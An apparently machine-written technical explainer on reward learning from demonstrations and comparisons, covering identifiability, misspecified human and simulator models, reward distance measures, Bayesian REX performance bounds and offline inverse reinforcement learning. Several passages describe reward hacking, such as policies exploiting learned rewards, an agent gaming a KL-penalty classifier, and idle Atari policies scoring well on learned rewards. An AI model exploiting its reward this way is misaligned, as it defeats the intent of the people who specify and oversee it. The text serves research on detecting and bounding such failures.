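Some errors in a learned reward would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the person. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards are consistent with each kind of data. Its results use two ways of changing a reward.

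Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The h terms in AIRL have this form. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except at the start and end. If the robot earned a point for each street it drove towards the depot and lost a point for each street it drove away, the best policy would stay the same. This holds in every environment, as long as γ is the same and Φ is zero wherever an episode ends.

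Redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of the same action but keeps their average the same. It is dangerous because it depends on the probabilities of the outcomes.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal demonstrator | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in the states visited |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann or maximum-entropy noise | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards in states that nobody can reach |
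| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, and rewards in states that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

The last row assumes that people make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that they compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip against a one-step clip. If the clips in each comparison are the same length, the added constant described earlier remains undetermined.

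The following example shows why redistribution matters. Suppose a careful stretch is worth 0.8, and a fast one ends in a near-collision a quarter of the time. Let the reward for a fast stretch be 1 + k if it ends cleanly and 1 − 3k if it ends in a near-collision. The average is

¾(1 + k) + ¼(1 − 3k) = 1

for every k. Driving fast is better, and demonstrations look the same whether k is 0 or 1. Now the robot moves to a busier depot where half of all fast stretches end in a near-collision. The average becomes 1 − k. With k = 0, driving fast is still worth 1 and remains the better choice. With k = 1 it is worth 0, and the robot should drive carefully. Other values of k make it as good or as bad as one likes.

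Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose the data leave redistribution open, and consider the states and actions whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment. For any choice of average rewards for them in that environment, some reward function produces those averages and still fits the data perfectly. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. A reward that depends only on the current state and action leaves no room for redistribution, but if people care about the outcome, it cannot express that preference.

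Comparisons can determine k. A clean fast stretch is worth 4k more than one with a near-collision, so people should prefer it 98% of the time if k = 1 and half the time if k = 0. Demonstrations from both depots would also help. One can check whether the ambiguity matters by fitting several rewards from different starting points and comparing the policies they produce when the dynamics change.

### A wrong model of the person

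Suppose c is 1, and the operator believes that policy A causes six near-collisions per episode when it causes four. The operator rejects policy A because 10 − c exceeds 14 − 6c. A learner that uses the true number infers that 10 − c ≥ 14 − 4c, so c is at least 4/3, which excludes the correct value. The learner still predicts all the operator's choices correctly, and more recordings would only increase its confidence.

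Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case a small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, they can take any dataset and any assumed model and construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by arbitrarily little in every state, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction is contrived, since the demonstrator departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

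They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ* holds the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · E[KL divergence between the person's actions and the model's].

The expectation on the right is over the states the person visits. With κ = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or an error of about 0.2. The paper assumes that the data identify a unique reward. The condition is that the log-probability of each action curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least κ. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues find simple navigation problems that violate the condition. In their experiments on gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and some real human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large reward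 errors when the condition was likely to hold.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They point out that several rewards usually fit the data equally well and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often the curvature condition holds. They measure reward error by how much it changes the ranking of policies, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Neither paper shows how large the error will be in an actual project.

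Evidence also suggests that the learner's model of the person matters more than how rational the person is. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inferring rewards using the correct model of an irrational person with always assuming Boltzmann noise. On random decision problems and a simulated car, the wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A learner that assumes foresight concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

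The assumed list of options can also be wrong, as when the operator switched off the robot to let a colleague past. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work that found this kind of mistake can be catastrophic.

Fitting the reward and the model of the person together does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that a single dataset cannot identify both if the learner only looks for the simplest joint explanation. A better test is to give the same people a task with known payoffs, as Knox and colleagues did with their delivery van, and check whether the method recovers them. In the example above, this would reveal the operator's exaggerated fear of fast driving if the test task involved fast driving.

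### A simulator that differs from the world

A wrong simulator can distort the reward as well as the policy. Suppose the true value of c is 2 and the simulator contains the straight-line error described earlier, so that policy A causes two near-collisions per episode instead of four. The demonstrator's rejection of policy A now implies 10 − c ≥ 14 − 2c, or c ≥ 4. Rejecting policy B still implies c ≤ 4. The simulator's error has shrunk the range for c from between 4/3 and 4 to the single value 4, which looks precise but is wrong. At c = 4, all three policies are worth 6 in the simulator, so training may return any of them. In reality, policy A is worth 6 and the demonstrator's policy is worth 8. Learning c from comparisons would avoid the false precision, but not the harm done by training in a wrong simulator.

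A first test is to run the demonstrator's policy in the simulator and compare its average features with those in the recordings. In this example the simulator would pass, because its error appears only far from the demonstrator's behaviour. The next test is to vary the uncertain parts of the simulator, such as how danger builds up over consecutive fast stretches, and see whether the inferred reward or the best policy changes. If either does, resolving the uncertainty requires limited live trials or better data on those parts.

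### Distances between reward functions

Comparing a learned reward with a reference reward without training a policy would be convenient, but subtracting their parameters doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 per delivery are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders, while doubling a reward changes its numbers without changing the ranking.

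EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures the distance between two rewards on a chosen distribution of states and actions. It is meant to predict how well a policy trained on the reward would perform. Tien and colleagues found that the choice of distribution can reverse which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward. In the feeding task, a reward fitted to noisy answers was closer than one fitted to perfect answers on the data used for fitting (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the states visited in policy training (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network also looked better than a smaller one on the fitting data and worse on the policy's data. When the reward could not observe the food, EPIC showed a large distance on both datasets.

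Skalse and Abate use a different measure, called STARC. They standardise each reward by finding the one with the smallest Euclidean length among all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping or redistribution, then rescaling that one to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their standardised versions. For given transition probabilities and a given discount rate, this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The rewards with k = 0 and k = 1 are therefore at distance zero in the first depot but not in the second.

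Both measures need a reference reward to compare with, and outside benchmarks nobody has the true one. A project can instead measure the distance between rewards fitted to separate halves of its data. A large distance is a warning, but a small one may only mean that both halves share a bias.

### What regularisation repairs

If the trained policy stays close to the policy that produced the data, the learned reward has less opportunity to mislead it. The earlier bound makes this precise. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data, for which the ratio C is 1. If π̂ scores at least as well as π₀ under the learned reward, then

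V(π₀) − V(π̂) ≤ (1 + C_π̂)·ε.

In the first example, ε is about 0.21, so a policy can be at most 1.2 worse than the demonstrator if it makes no episode more than five times as likely as it is in the data.

Most methods instead use a weaker restriction, a penalty on the KL divergence from π₀, which is the average logarithm of this ratio under the new policy. An episode that makes up 1% of the new policy's behaviour and is 10,000 times rarer in the data adds only about 0.09 to the divergence. If the learned reward is very wrong about that episode, the penalty may not prevent the policy from exploiting the error.

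The best recent measurements come from language models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and fitted models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated up to 8,192 answers and selected the one that the small model scored highest. Choosing the best of N answers corresponds to a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8 for N = 8,192. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true reward first rises with the square root of the divergence and then falls.

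Aouad and colleagues found that the height of the peak grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. But growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. Their theory implies that the permitted divergence should grow with log M, so doubling that divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The experiments involved no policy training or human judges.

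Other ways of using comparisons have the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in selection among several answers, and in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

An agent can also learn to exploit the penalty. Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty estimated by a classifier to their learned rewards, and performance got worse. The agent found behaviour that scored well on both the reward and the classifier. Even an exact penalty does not correct a bias in people's answers, a missing feature or a wrong simulator. It also keeps the policy away from good behaviour that is missing from the data.

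### A test procedure

1. Divide the data by recording, so that no recording contributes to both the fitting and the test comparisons. Report accuracy, and compare the loss with the minimum set by ties and by how often people contradict themselves on repeated questions.
2. List the features that occur together in the data, and have people compare clips that separate them. Change one input at a time and check that the reward moves in the right direction.
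3. Give the same people a similar task with known payoffs, and check that the method recovers them.
4. Fit several rewards, using different starting points and different parts of the data.
5. Run the demonstrator's policy in the simulator and compare its features with the recordings. Then vary the doubtful parts of the simulator and repeat the fitting where it depends on them.
6. Freeze each reward and train a new policy from scratch, saving it at regular intervals. Ask people to compare clips from successive versions without showing them the predicted rewards. If they begin to prefer earlier versions while predicted reward is still rising, the policy is exploiting the reward.
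7. If a policy is bad, score it and a good recording under the learned reward. If the bad policy scores higher, correct the reward; otherwise, improve the training.
8. Use a classifier to find the new policy's least familiar clips, have people compare them, refit the reward and return to step 6.
9. Test the resulting policies under each reward and each plausible version of the simulator. Keep all the rewards that pass, since a bound on a policy's value has to allow for every one of them.

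## Bounding a policy's value when the reward is uncertain

Several reward functions usually pass the tests above, and a policy's value can differ widely between them. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the policy needs a figure that its value is unlikely to fall below.

### The evaluation problem

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, state the problem for someone who has demonstrations D, a policy π and an environment with an unknown reward. The aim is to compute a number L from D such that

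P(V(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V(π) is the policy's value under the demonstrator's true reward and δ is a small probability, usually 0.05.

For the delivery robot, perfect demonstrations imply that c is between 4/3 and 4. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 8/3, and c is below 3.87 with 95% probability. All three policies lose value as c rises, so the 95% lower bound for each is its value at c = 3.87.

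| Policy | Average value | 5% lower bound | 5% lower bound on the gain over the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 7.3 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Policy A | 3.3 | −1.5 | −7.6 |
| Policy B | 6.7 | 6.1 | −1.3 |

The demonstrator and policy B have almost the same lower bound, but switching to policy B could still lower the value by 1.3. Policy B's value is lowest when c is large, but it compares worst with the demonstrator when c is small. An operator considering replacing current practice should therefore bound the difference in value directly instead of comparing two separate bounds.

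### A bound from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2017) gave the first practical method of this kind in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They bound a policy's loss, which is how far its value falls below that of the best policy under the same reward.

1. Sample reward functions from the reward posterior, using the Boltzmann model of the demonstrator. Rescale each set of weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, because doubling the weights would otherwise double the loss.
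2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and calculate the loss of the policy being evaluated.
3. Sort the losses and find the 95th percentile.
4. Move a few places further up the list, to allow for the limited number of samples.

In the grid-world experiments, each run kept about 495 sampled rewards. The 95th percentile would be the 471st smallest loss, but step 4 uses the 478th instead. This adjustment covers only the error from sampling the posterior, and drawing more samples will not help if the posterior itself is wrong.

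Brown and Niekum compare their bound with a worst-case one that uses only feature expectations. When the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, a policy's largest possible loss against an optimal demonstrator is the largest difference between their expectations for any single feature. For the robot's policy A this is 4, because it makes 14 deliveries and the demonstrator makes 10. But the reward that produces this loss penalizes deliveries, and the posterior gives such rewards little weight because the demonstrations make them unlikely.

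In a driving simulator, the worst-case and posterior-based bounds ranked two policies in opposite orders. Given one demonstration of safe driving, the worst-case method assigned a larger possible loss to a policy that avoided every collision (5.51) than to one that tried to hit other cars (4.11). The safe policy preferred the right lane, which the demonstrator did not, and lane features are active much more often than the collision feature. The posterior-based bounds correctly ranked the safe policy as better, with a possible loss of 0.85 compared with 2.44 for the other policy.

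The new method also needs far fewer demonstrations than earlier guarantees. On 200 random grid worlds, Brown and Niekum bounded the loss of policies trained with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With one demonstration, their bound was too high by 0.94 on average, while a bound derived from work by Syed and Schapire was too high by 143. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as close. The new bound was a correct upper bound in 98% of trials.

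Much of this gain comes from assuming a prior and a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, neither of which the older bound needs. When Brown and Niekum tested demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time, their bounds were highly accurate when the Boltzmann confidence parameter was between about 1 and 10. At 50, the bounds often underestimated the loss, because the method treated the mistakes as deliberate. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so someone who copies a standard setting could easily get a bound that is too low.

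The same samples can also improve a policy. In a small navigation task, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. Brown and Niekum changed the policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99th percentile of its loss. The resulting policy avoided the red cells, while the policy for the most likely reward was riskier.

### Bayesian REX

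Brown and Niekum's method has to solve a control problem for every sampled reward. In an Atari game, this would take more than ten hours of training per sample. Bayesian REX, the method in the 2020 paper, avoids this step by learning from ranked recordings, as T-REX does.

1. Rank some recordings. The Atari experiments used 12 per game, which gives 66 pairs.
2. Train a network that turns each game state into 64 features. The network learns to predict the rankings and also does some tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next state or the action between two states. These extra tasks make it less likely to keep only the features that happen to explain 66 labels.
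3. Freeze the features and add them up over each recording. Call the total for recording i Φ_i.
4. Sample weights for the network's last layer. Start with random weights w, change them slightly and rescale them to length 1. Accept the new weights if they are more probable than the old ones, and otherwise accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. Repeat many times.
5. Run the policy 100 times and average its feature totals, which gives its feature expectations μ(π).
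6. Put the sampled weights in the rows of a matrix W and calculate W·μ(π). This gives the policy's value under every sampled reward.
7. Sort these values and take the one 5% of the way up the list. This is the lower bound for δ = 0.05.

In step 4, the probability of a set of weights w is proportional to its prior probability times the Bradley–Terry probability of each ranked pair, where w·Φ_i is the total reward of recording i. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels in the ratio.

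In the robot example, suppose the sampler returns c = 1.5, 2.5 and 3.9. The rows of W are then (1, −1.5), (1, −2.5) and (1, −3.9). Multiplying them by policy A's feature expectations, (14, 4), gives 8, 4 and −1.6. A real run uses thousands of rows, and evaluating another policy requires repeating only the last three steps.

With 66 preferences, Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using a simulator.

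Bayesian REX needs demonstrations of varied quality. On small grid worlds, its average policy loss was 0.006 with 20 ranked random demonstrations, slightly better than the 0.009 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with 20 optimal ones. When every demonstration was optimal and the comparisons came from automatically ranking them above random behaviour, its loss was 0.034. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the better choice for a small problem with only a few good, unranked demonstrations.

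### What the Atari bounds caught and missed

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on four versions of an agent, saved at successive stages of training on the true score, and on a policy that did nothing. The results for Beam Rider, a shooting game, were as follows.

| Policy | Average predicted value | 5% lower bound | True score | Episode length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
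| Version 2 | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| Version 3 | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| Version 4 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The weights have a fixed length, so the predicted values are not in game points and only their order can be compared with the true scores. The idle policy has the highest average value across the sampled rewards but the lowest lower bound, and its true score is also the lowest.

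The idle policy survives until the emulator times out, so it collects a tiny reward about 100,000 times. Its average predicted value is 0.001 per step, and its lower bound is −0.016 per step. The lower bound made it possible to detect the policy because some sampled rewards were slightly positive for an idle step and others were slightly negative.

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the samples varied too little to give the idle policy a low bound. That policy again scored 0, but its lower bound was 842.5, compared with 25.3 for the best saved version. Adding one ranked recording of idle play and resampling lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2.

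Breakout shows the opposite mistake as well. The table includes a policy trained on the most probable reward, which played very well.

| Policy | Average before | Lower bound before | Average after | Lower bound after | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Version 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Version 3 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| Version 4 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
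| Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

With the original 12 ranked recordings, the best policy had by far the lowest bound, and the idle policy ranked above version 1. Brown and colleagues suggest that the best policy looked risky because no recording had scored more than 32. It hit layers of bricks that were never hit in the recordings, and the rankings did not show whether hitting those bricks was desirable. They then added one recording of the best policy, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. The bounds then put all six policies in the right order.

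A very low bound is therefore a good reason to have someone watch the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad. The fix in Breakout is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the added rankings covered the same two policies whose bounds had been misleading.

The bound can also favour a policy trained on the learned reward over a better one. In another Beam Rider test, with 2,000 steps of play from each policy, a policy trained on the learned reward had a lower bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while one trained on the game's own score had a lower bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. If all the sampled rewards share the error that the policy learned to exploit, the lower bound will include it too.

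Episode length also distorted the bounds in Space Invaders. A human player who hid behind a barrier and never fired had a higher bound than one who shot aliens in two of the columns (39.0 against 25.9), mainly because hiding prolonged the game. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the order was correct. Comparing policies over the same number of steps is a good idea whenever their episodes differ greatly in length.

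Two other ways of representing uncertainty needed less computation but were less reliable. Five separately trained T-REX networks gave the best saved version in Beam Rider a lower bound of −304, well below the worst version's −119.5. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, gave the idle policy in Seaquest a lower bound of 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for the best version.

### What the bound assumes

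Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior well, and the preferences are accurate. Step 4 varies only the last layer, so the bound does not account for errors in the frozen features.

Suppose the robot's near-collision feature stops counting at two per episode, like the faulty reward in the previous section, and comparisons of short clips give the same distribution for c as before. If near-collisions follow a Poisson distribution, the feature's average falls from 4 to 1.9 under policy A and from 1 to 0.9 for the demonstrator. Policy A's lower bound rises from −1.5 to 6.7, above the demonstrator's 6.5.

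The posterior can also concentrate on the wrong values of c if the model of the person is wrong, for example because the operator judges clips by regret or believes that fast driving is more dangerous than it is.

Even a prior that looks neutral can change the bound. One could treat all values of 1/c between 1/4 and 3/4 as equally likely, instead of all values of c between 4/3 and 4. The range is the same, but expressed in near-collisions per delivery instead of deliveries per near-collision. Policy A's average value then rises from 3.3 to 5.2, and its lower bound from −1.5 to −0.5. When two reasonable priors lead to different decisions, more comparisons are needed.

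Bayesian REX's prior also rules out any reward function that gives the lowest-ranked recording a negative total. This may have helped the idle policies, because adding a constant to every step's reward favours longer episodes, although Brown and colleagues argue that the prior only shifts the range of predicted returns. The printed formula for the prior is wrong, since it tests whether an exponential is negative, which is never true. The accompanying text describes the correct test, which is whether w·Φ is negative for the lowest-ranked recording.

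Finally, the method assumes that μ(π) is known, although step 5 only estimates it. Policy A's near-collisions have a standard deviation of 2 per episode, so their average over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.2. At c = 3.87, an error of that size changes the value by almost 0.8, which the posterior's 5% quantile does not account for. A simple remedy is to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the reward and another 2.5% for the feature expectations. If the delivery count is exact, policy A's bound becomes −3.3 with 100 rollouts and −1.9 with 10,000.

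The problem's original name makes these rollouts easy to overlook. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier workshop version of the work, Brown and Niekum (2019) called it "high-confidence off-policy evaluation for imitation learning". Off-policy evaluation normally means estimating a policy's value from data that another policy produced, but they ran each evaluation policy 30 times in the game to estimate its feature expectations. The name in the 2020 paper is more accurate because it omits "off-policy". Bounding a policy's value from logged data alone requires a different method.

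Comparison with the workshop version also shows how sensitive the results can be to the setup. In Breakout, the workshop version gave a lower bound of −134.9 for the idle policy and 75.7 for the policy trained on the most probable reward. The 2020 version, before its correction, gave 1.0 for the idle policy and −370.2 for the trained one. Both versions used the same 12 recordings, but the features, the prior and the length of the idle episodes differed.

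More recent work also accounts for errors in the environment's dynamics. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) samples transition probabilities together with rewards, but uses the samples to choose policies rather than to bound the value of a given one. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows how an error in the reward parameters carries over to the value of the policy that generated the data. The error in value can be larger for a new policy, because its value may depend on features that the data barely tested.

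### Credible bounds and guaranteed frequencies

The condition P(V(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ has two meanings. For δ = 0.05, Bayesian REX computes a credible bound, which means that, given the data, the posterior assigns 95% probability to rewards under which the policy's value is at least L. A frequentist bound treats the true reward as fixed and the data as random. If many teams each collected new data and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct, whatever the true reward was.

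In the robot example, perfect demonstrations are the same every time, so policy A's credible bound is always −1.5. That bound is correct every time if c is 3, where policy A is worth 2, but wrong every time if c is 3.9, where policy A is worth −1.6. The bound is correct 95% of the time only when averaged over the prior on c. To be correct for every c in the range, it would have to be −2, policy A's value at c = 4.

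Brown and Niekum's figure of 98% is also an average of this kind. They drew the true rewards from their prior, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often the bound would be right for one particular operator.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a frequentist guarantee for a fixed policy, with no assumptions about how it was trained. It uses the policy's results on sampled tasks to bound how often the policy will reach a chosen level of performance on new ones. For example, if a policy passes all of 300 randomly drawn tasks, we can say with 99% confidence that it fails fewer than about 1.5% of such tasks. But this requires a known test of success, which we don't have when the reward is unknown.

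*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets a frequentist guarantee from demonstrations by constructing a set of policies that contains the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is demanding, however. One of its ingredients is a limit on the squared Hellinger distance between the behaviour of the cloned policy and the expert's,

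4·|S|·log(|A|/δ) / n,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and n is the number of demonstrations. For ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 148/n. The squared distance can never exceed 2, so the limit provides no information with 70 demonstrations or fewer.

### Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

A bound can also help decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stop when the posterior probability that a policy's regret is below a chosen limit is high enough. To make the limit easier to interpret, they express regret as

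(V(best policy) − V(π)) / (V(best policy) − V(random policy)).

A perfect policy has a regret of 0%, and a random one has a regret of 100%. Suppose c is 3 and the random policy, which drives fast on a random half of its stretches, makes 11.3 deliveries with 1.7 near-collisions, as in the D-REX example. It is worth 11.3 − 3 × 1.7 = 6.2, while the demonstrator's policy is worth 7. Policy B is worth 6.5, so its regret is (7 − 6.5)/(7 − 6.2), or about 63%. The percentage is high because random driving does quite well here, so it helps to report the raw loss of 0.5 too. Trinh and colleagues also offer a different criterion, based on whether the policy beats a known baseline by a required margin.

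Under this rule, the robot keeps requesting demonstrations if repetitive ones leave the policy's regret uncertain. A rule that stops once the learned policy no longer changes could stop too early in that case. The robot can also choose a policy without identifying the exact reward. The demonstrator's policy is the best of the three for every c between 4/3 and 4, so the evidence is already enough to choose it. On small grid worlds, Trinh and colleagues found that their upper bounds on regret were correct in almost all cases and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

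In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask whether a short test can show that an agent acts on someone's values, without evaluating its whole policy. Suppose the operator's c is 3, so the demonstrator's policy is the best of the three. The operator could ask another robot whether it strictly prefers 10 deliveries with one near-collision both to 14 with four and to 8 with an average of half a near-collision. If it answers yes to both, its c must lie between 4/3 and 4, and it will choose the same policy as the operator.

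The test assumes that the robot shares the operator's features and chooses the best actions under the reward that its answers reveal. Under these assumptions, Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that a few preference questions can verify exact alignment, and that watching the robot in two specially designed environments can verify it across an infinite family of environments. If the operator can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible. A robot whose training has gone wrong may answer questions about outcomes correctly and still drive badly, so it would also need a driving test.

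## Learning a reward from a fixed dataset

Batch methods replace each step that needs a simulator with work on recorded transitions.

| With a simulator | With a fixed log |
|---|---|
| Run a policy to get its feature expectations | Estimate them by chaining single logged steps |
| Solve a control problem for each candidate reward | Infer action values from the demonstrator's choices, or plan in a model fitted to the log |
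| Generate clips for people to compare | Pick clips from the log, or generate them in the fitted model |
| Train the policy by trial and error | Train it on logged transitions scored by the learned reward, with a penalty for unfamiliar actions |

### Feature expectations from single steps

Averaging whole episodes gives feature expectations only for the behaviour policy. For any other policy π, let μ(s, a) be the expected feature totals after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Then

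μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π chooses there. A logged transition provides s, a and s′, and π provides a′, so it doesn't matter that another policy produced the recording. LSTD-μ, which Klein and colleagues introduced in 2011, solves this equation by least squares for all features at once. Donghun Lee and colleagues (2019) use a neural network instead and call the result deep successor features.

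For the delivery robot, suppose a careful stretch causes 0.05 near-collisions on average, and a fast stretch causes 0.11 after a careful one but 0.52 after another fast one. These rates reproduce the totals for all three policies, apart from rounding. About three-quarters of policy A's episodes have nine or more fast stretches, compared with one in 7,000 of the demonstrator's, so hardly any logged episodes look like policy A's. But 1,000 logged episodes contain about 800 cases of one fast stretch following another. Chaining the steps therefore gives the correct 4 near-collisions for policy A, with a standard error of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the demonstrator's average.

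This works only if the recorded state includes the speed on the previous stretch. Without it, every fast stretch seems to cause 0.22 near-collisions, and the estimate for policy A falls to about 2. This is the same error as in the earlier straight-line model, and a longer log would not correct it.

Shin and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning from logged demonstrations used simple environments with discrete actions and hand-made features, or needed demonstrations that were optimal for the task.

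### Inference without a control problem

Economists have inferred rewards from logs for decades, because they can't rerun people's careers or purchases. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that economists' dynamic discrete choice models are the same probabilistic model as entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning. Rust's 1987 algorithm solved the control problem for each candidate reward. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided this by using the observed frequency of each choice.

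Their idea is easy to derive in the maximum-entropy model. If the noise has scale 1, then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′) | s, a].

The log supplies everything here except V. Any V fits the choices equally well, which is the potential-shaping ambiguity again. To settle it, choose a reference action a₀ and declare its reward to be zero in every state. Then

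V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ·E[V(s′) | s, a₀],

which needs only the evaluation of one fixed action and no search for the best policy. For the robot, careful driving could be the reference action, since a careful stretch is worth the same throughout the episode. Where the reference action's true reward varies between states, calling it zero can lead to wrong predictions once the dynamics change. The method also breaks down in states where the demonstrator never chose a₀, because the logarithm is then infinite.

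Kang notes that every classical method has some limitation, such as the number of states it can handle, the need to estimate transition probabilities, or instability and bias when temporal-difference methods approximate the values.

SCIRL (Klein et al., 2012) treats the problem as classification. It estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E(s, a) from the log, then fits weights w to make w·μ_E(s, a) highest for the action the demonstrator chose. These weights define the learned reward, and fitting them does not require computing a new policy. However, μ_E is hard to estimate for actions the demonstrator rarely took.

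AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) produces an approximate reward posterior in one training run. One network outputs a distribution over rewards, while another learns action values that explain the demonstrator's choices. A penalty keeps the two consistent by encouraging Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) to be a likely reward under the distribution for each pair of consecutive logged steps. The spread of this distribution is useful for bounding a policy's value, but for actions missing from the log it mostly reflects the prior and how the network generalizes.

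*BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the usual loop of updating the reward and then the policy, but does all of it on the log. Its inner step is conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that adds the term

log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

to the loss for each logged action a. The term lowers the values of actions that the log does not contain.

### Learned dynamics and pessimism

A model fitted to the log makes rollouts possible again, but a policy trained in it will seek out places where the model is too optimistic. The usual remedy is pessimism. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as choosing the policy

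π̂ = argmax over π of [ min over T̃ ∈ 𝒯, R̃ ∈ ℛ of V(π; T̃, R̃) ].

Here 𝒯 is the set of transition models that fit the log nearly as well as the best one, and ℛ is the corresponding set of rewards. The minimum is hard to compute, so in practice they train several models of each kind on resampled data and maximize

E[Σ R̂(s, a) − λ_R·u_R(s, a) − λ_T·u_T(s, a)]

in the average transition model. R̂ is the average reward, u_R is the largest disagreement between two reward models, and u_T is the largest disagreement between two transition models multiplied by the highest possible total reward, R_max.

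This can give a lower bound because the error can be bounded as the fitted model's transitions in an episode are replaced with the true ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected total by at most R_max times the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. If u_T is at least that large at every step, subtracting it covers the whole error, and the same reasoning applies to the reward. But a few networks are not guaranteed to disagree enough. Pace and colleagues say that the theory's exact settings can't be estimated and that the user has to choose λ_R and λ_T. They use values from 0.1 to 1.

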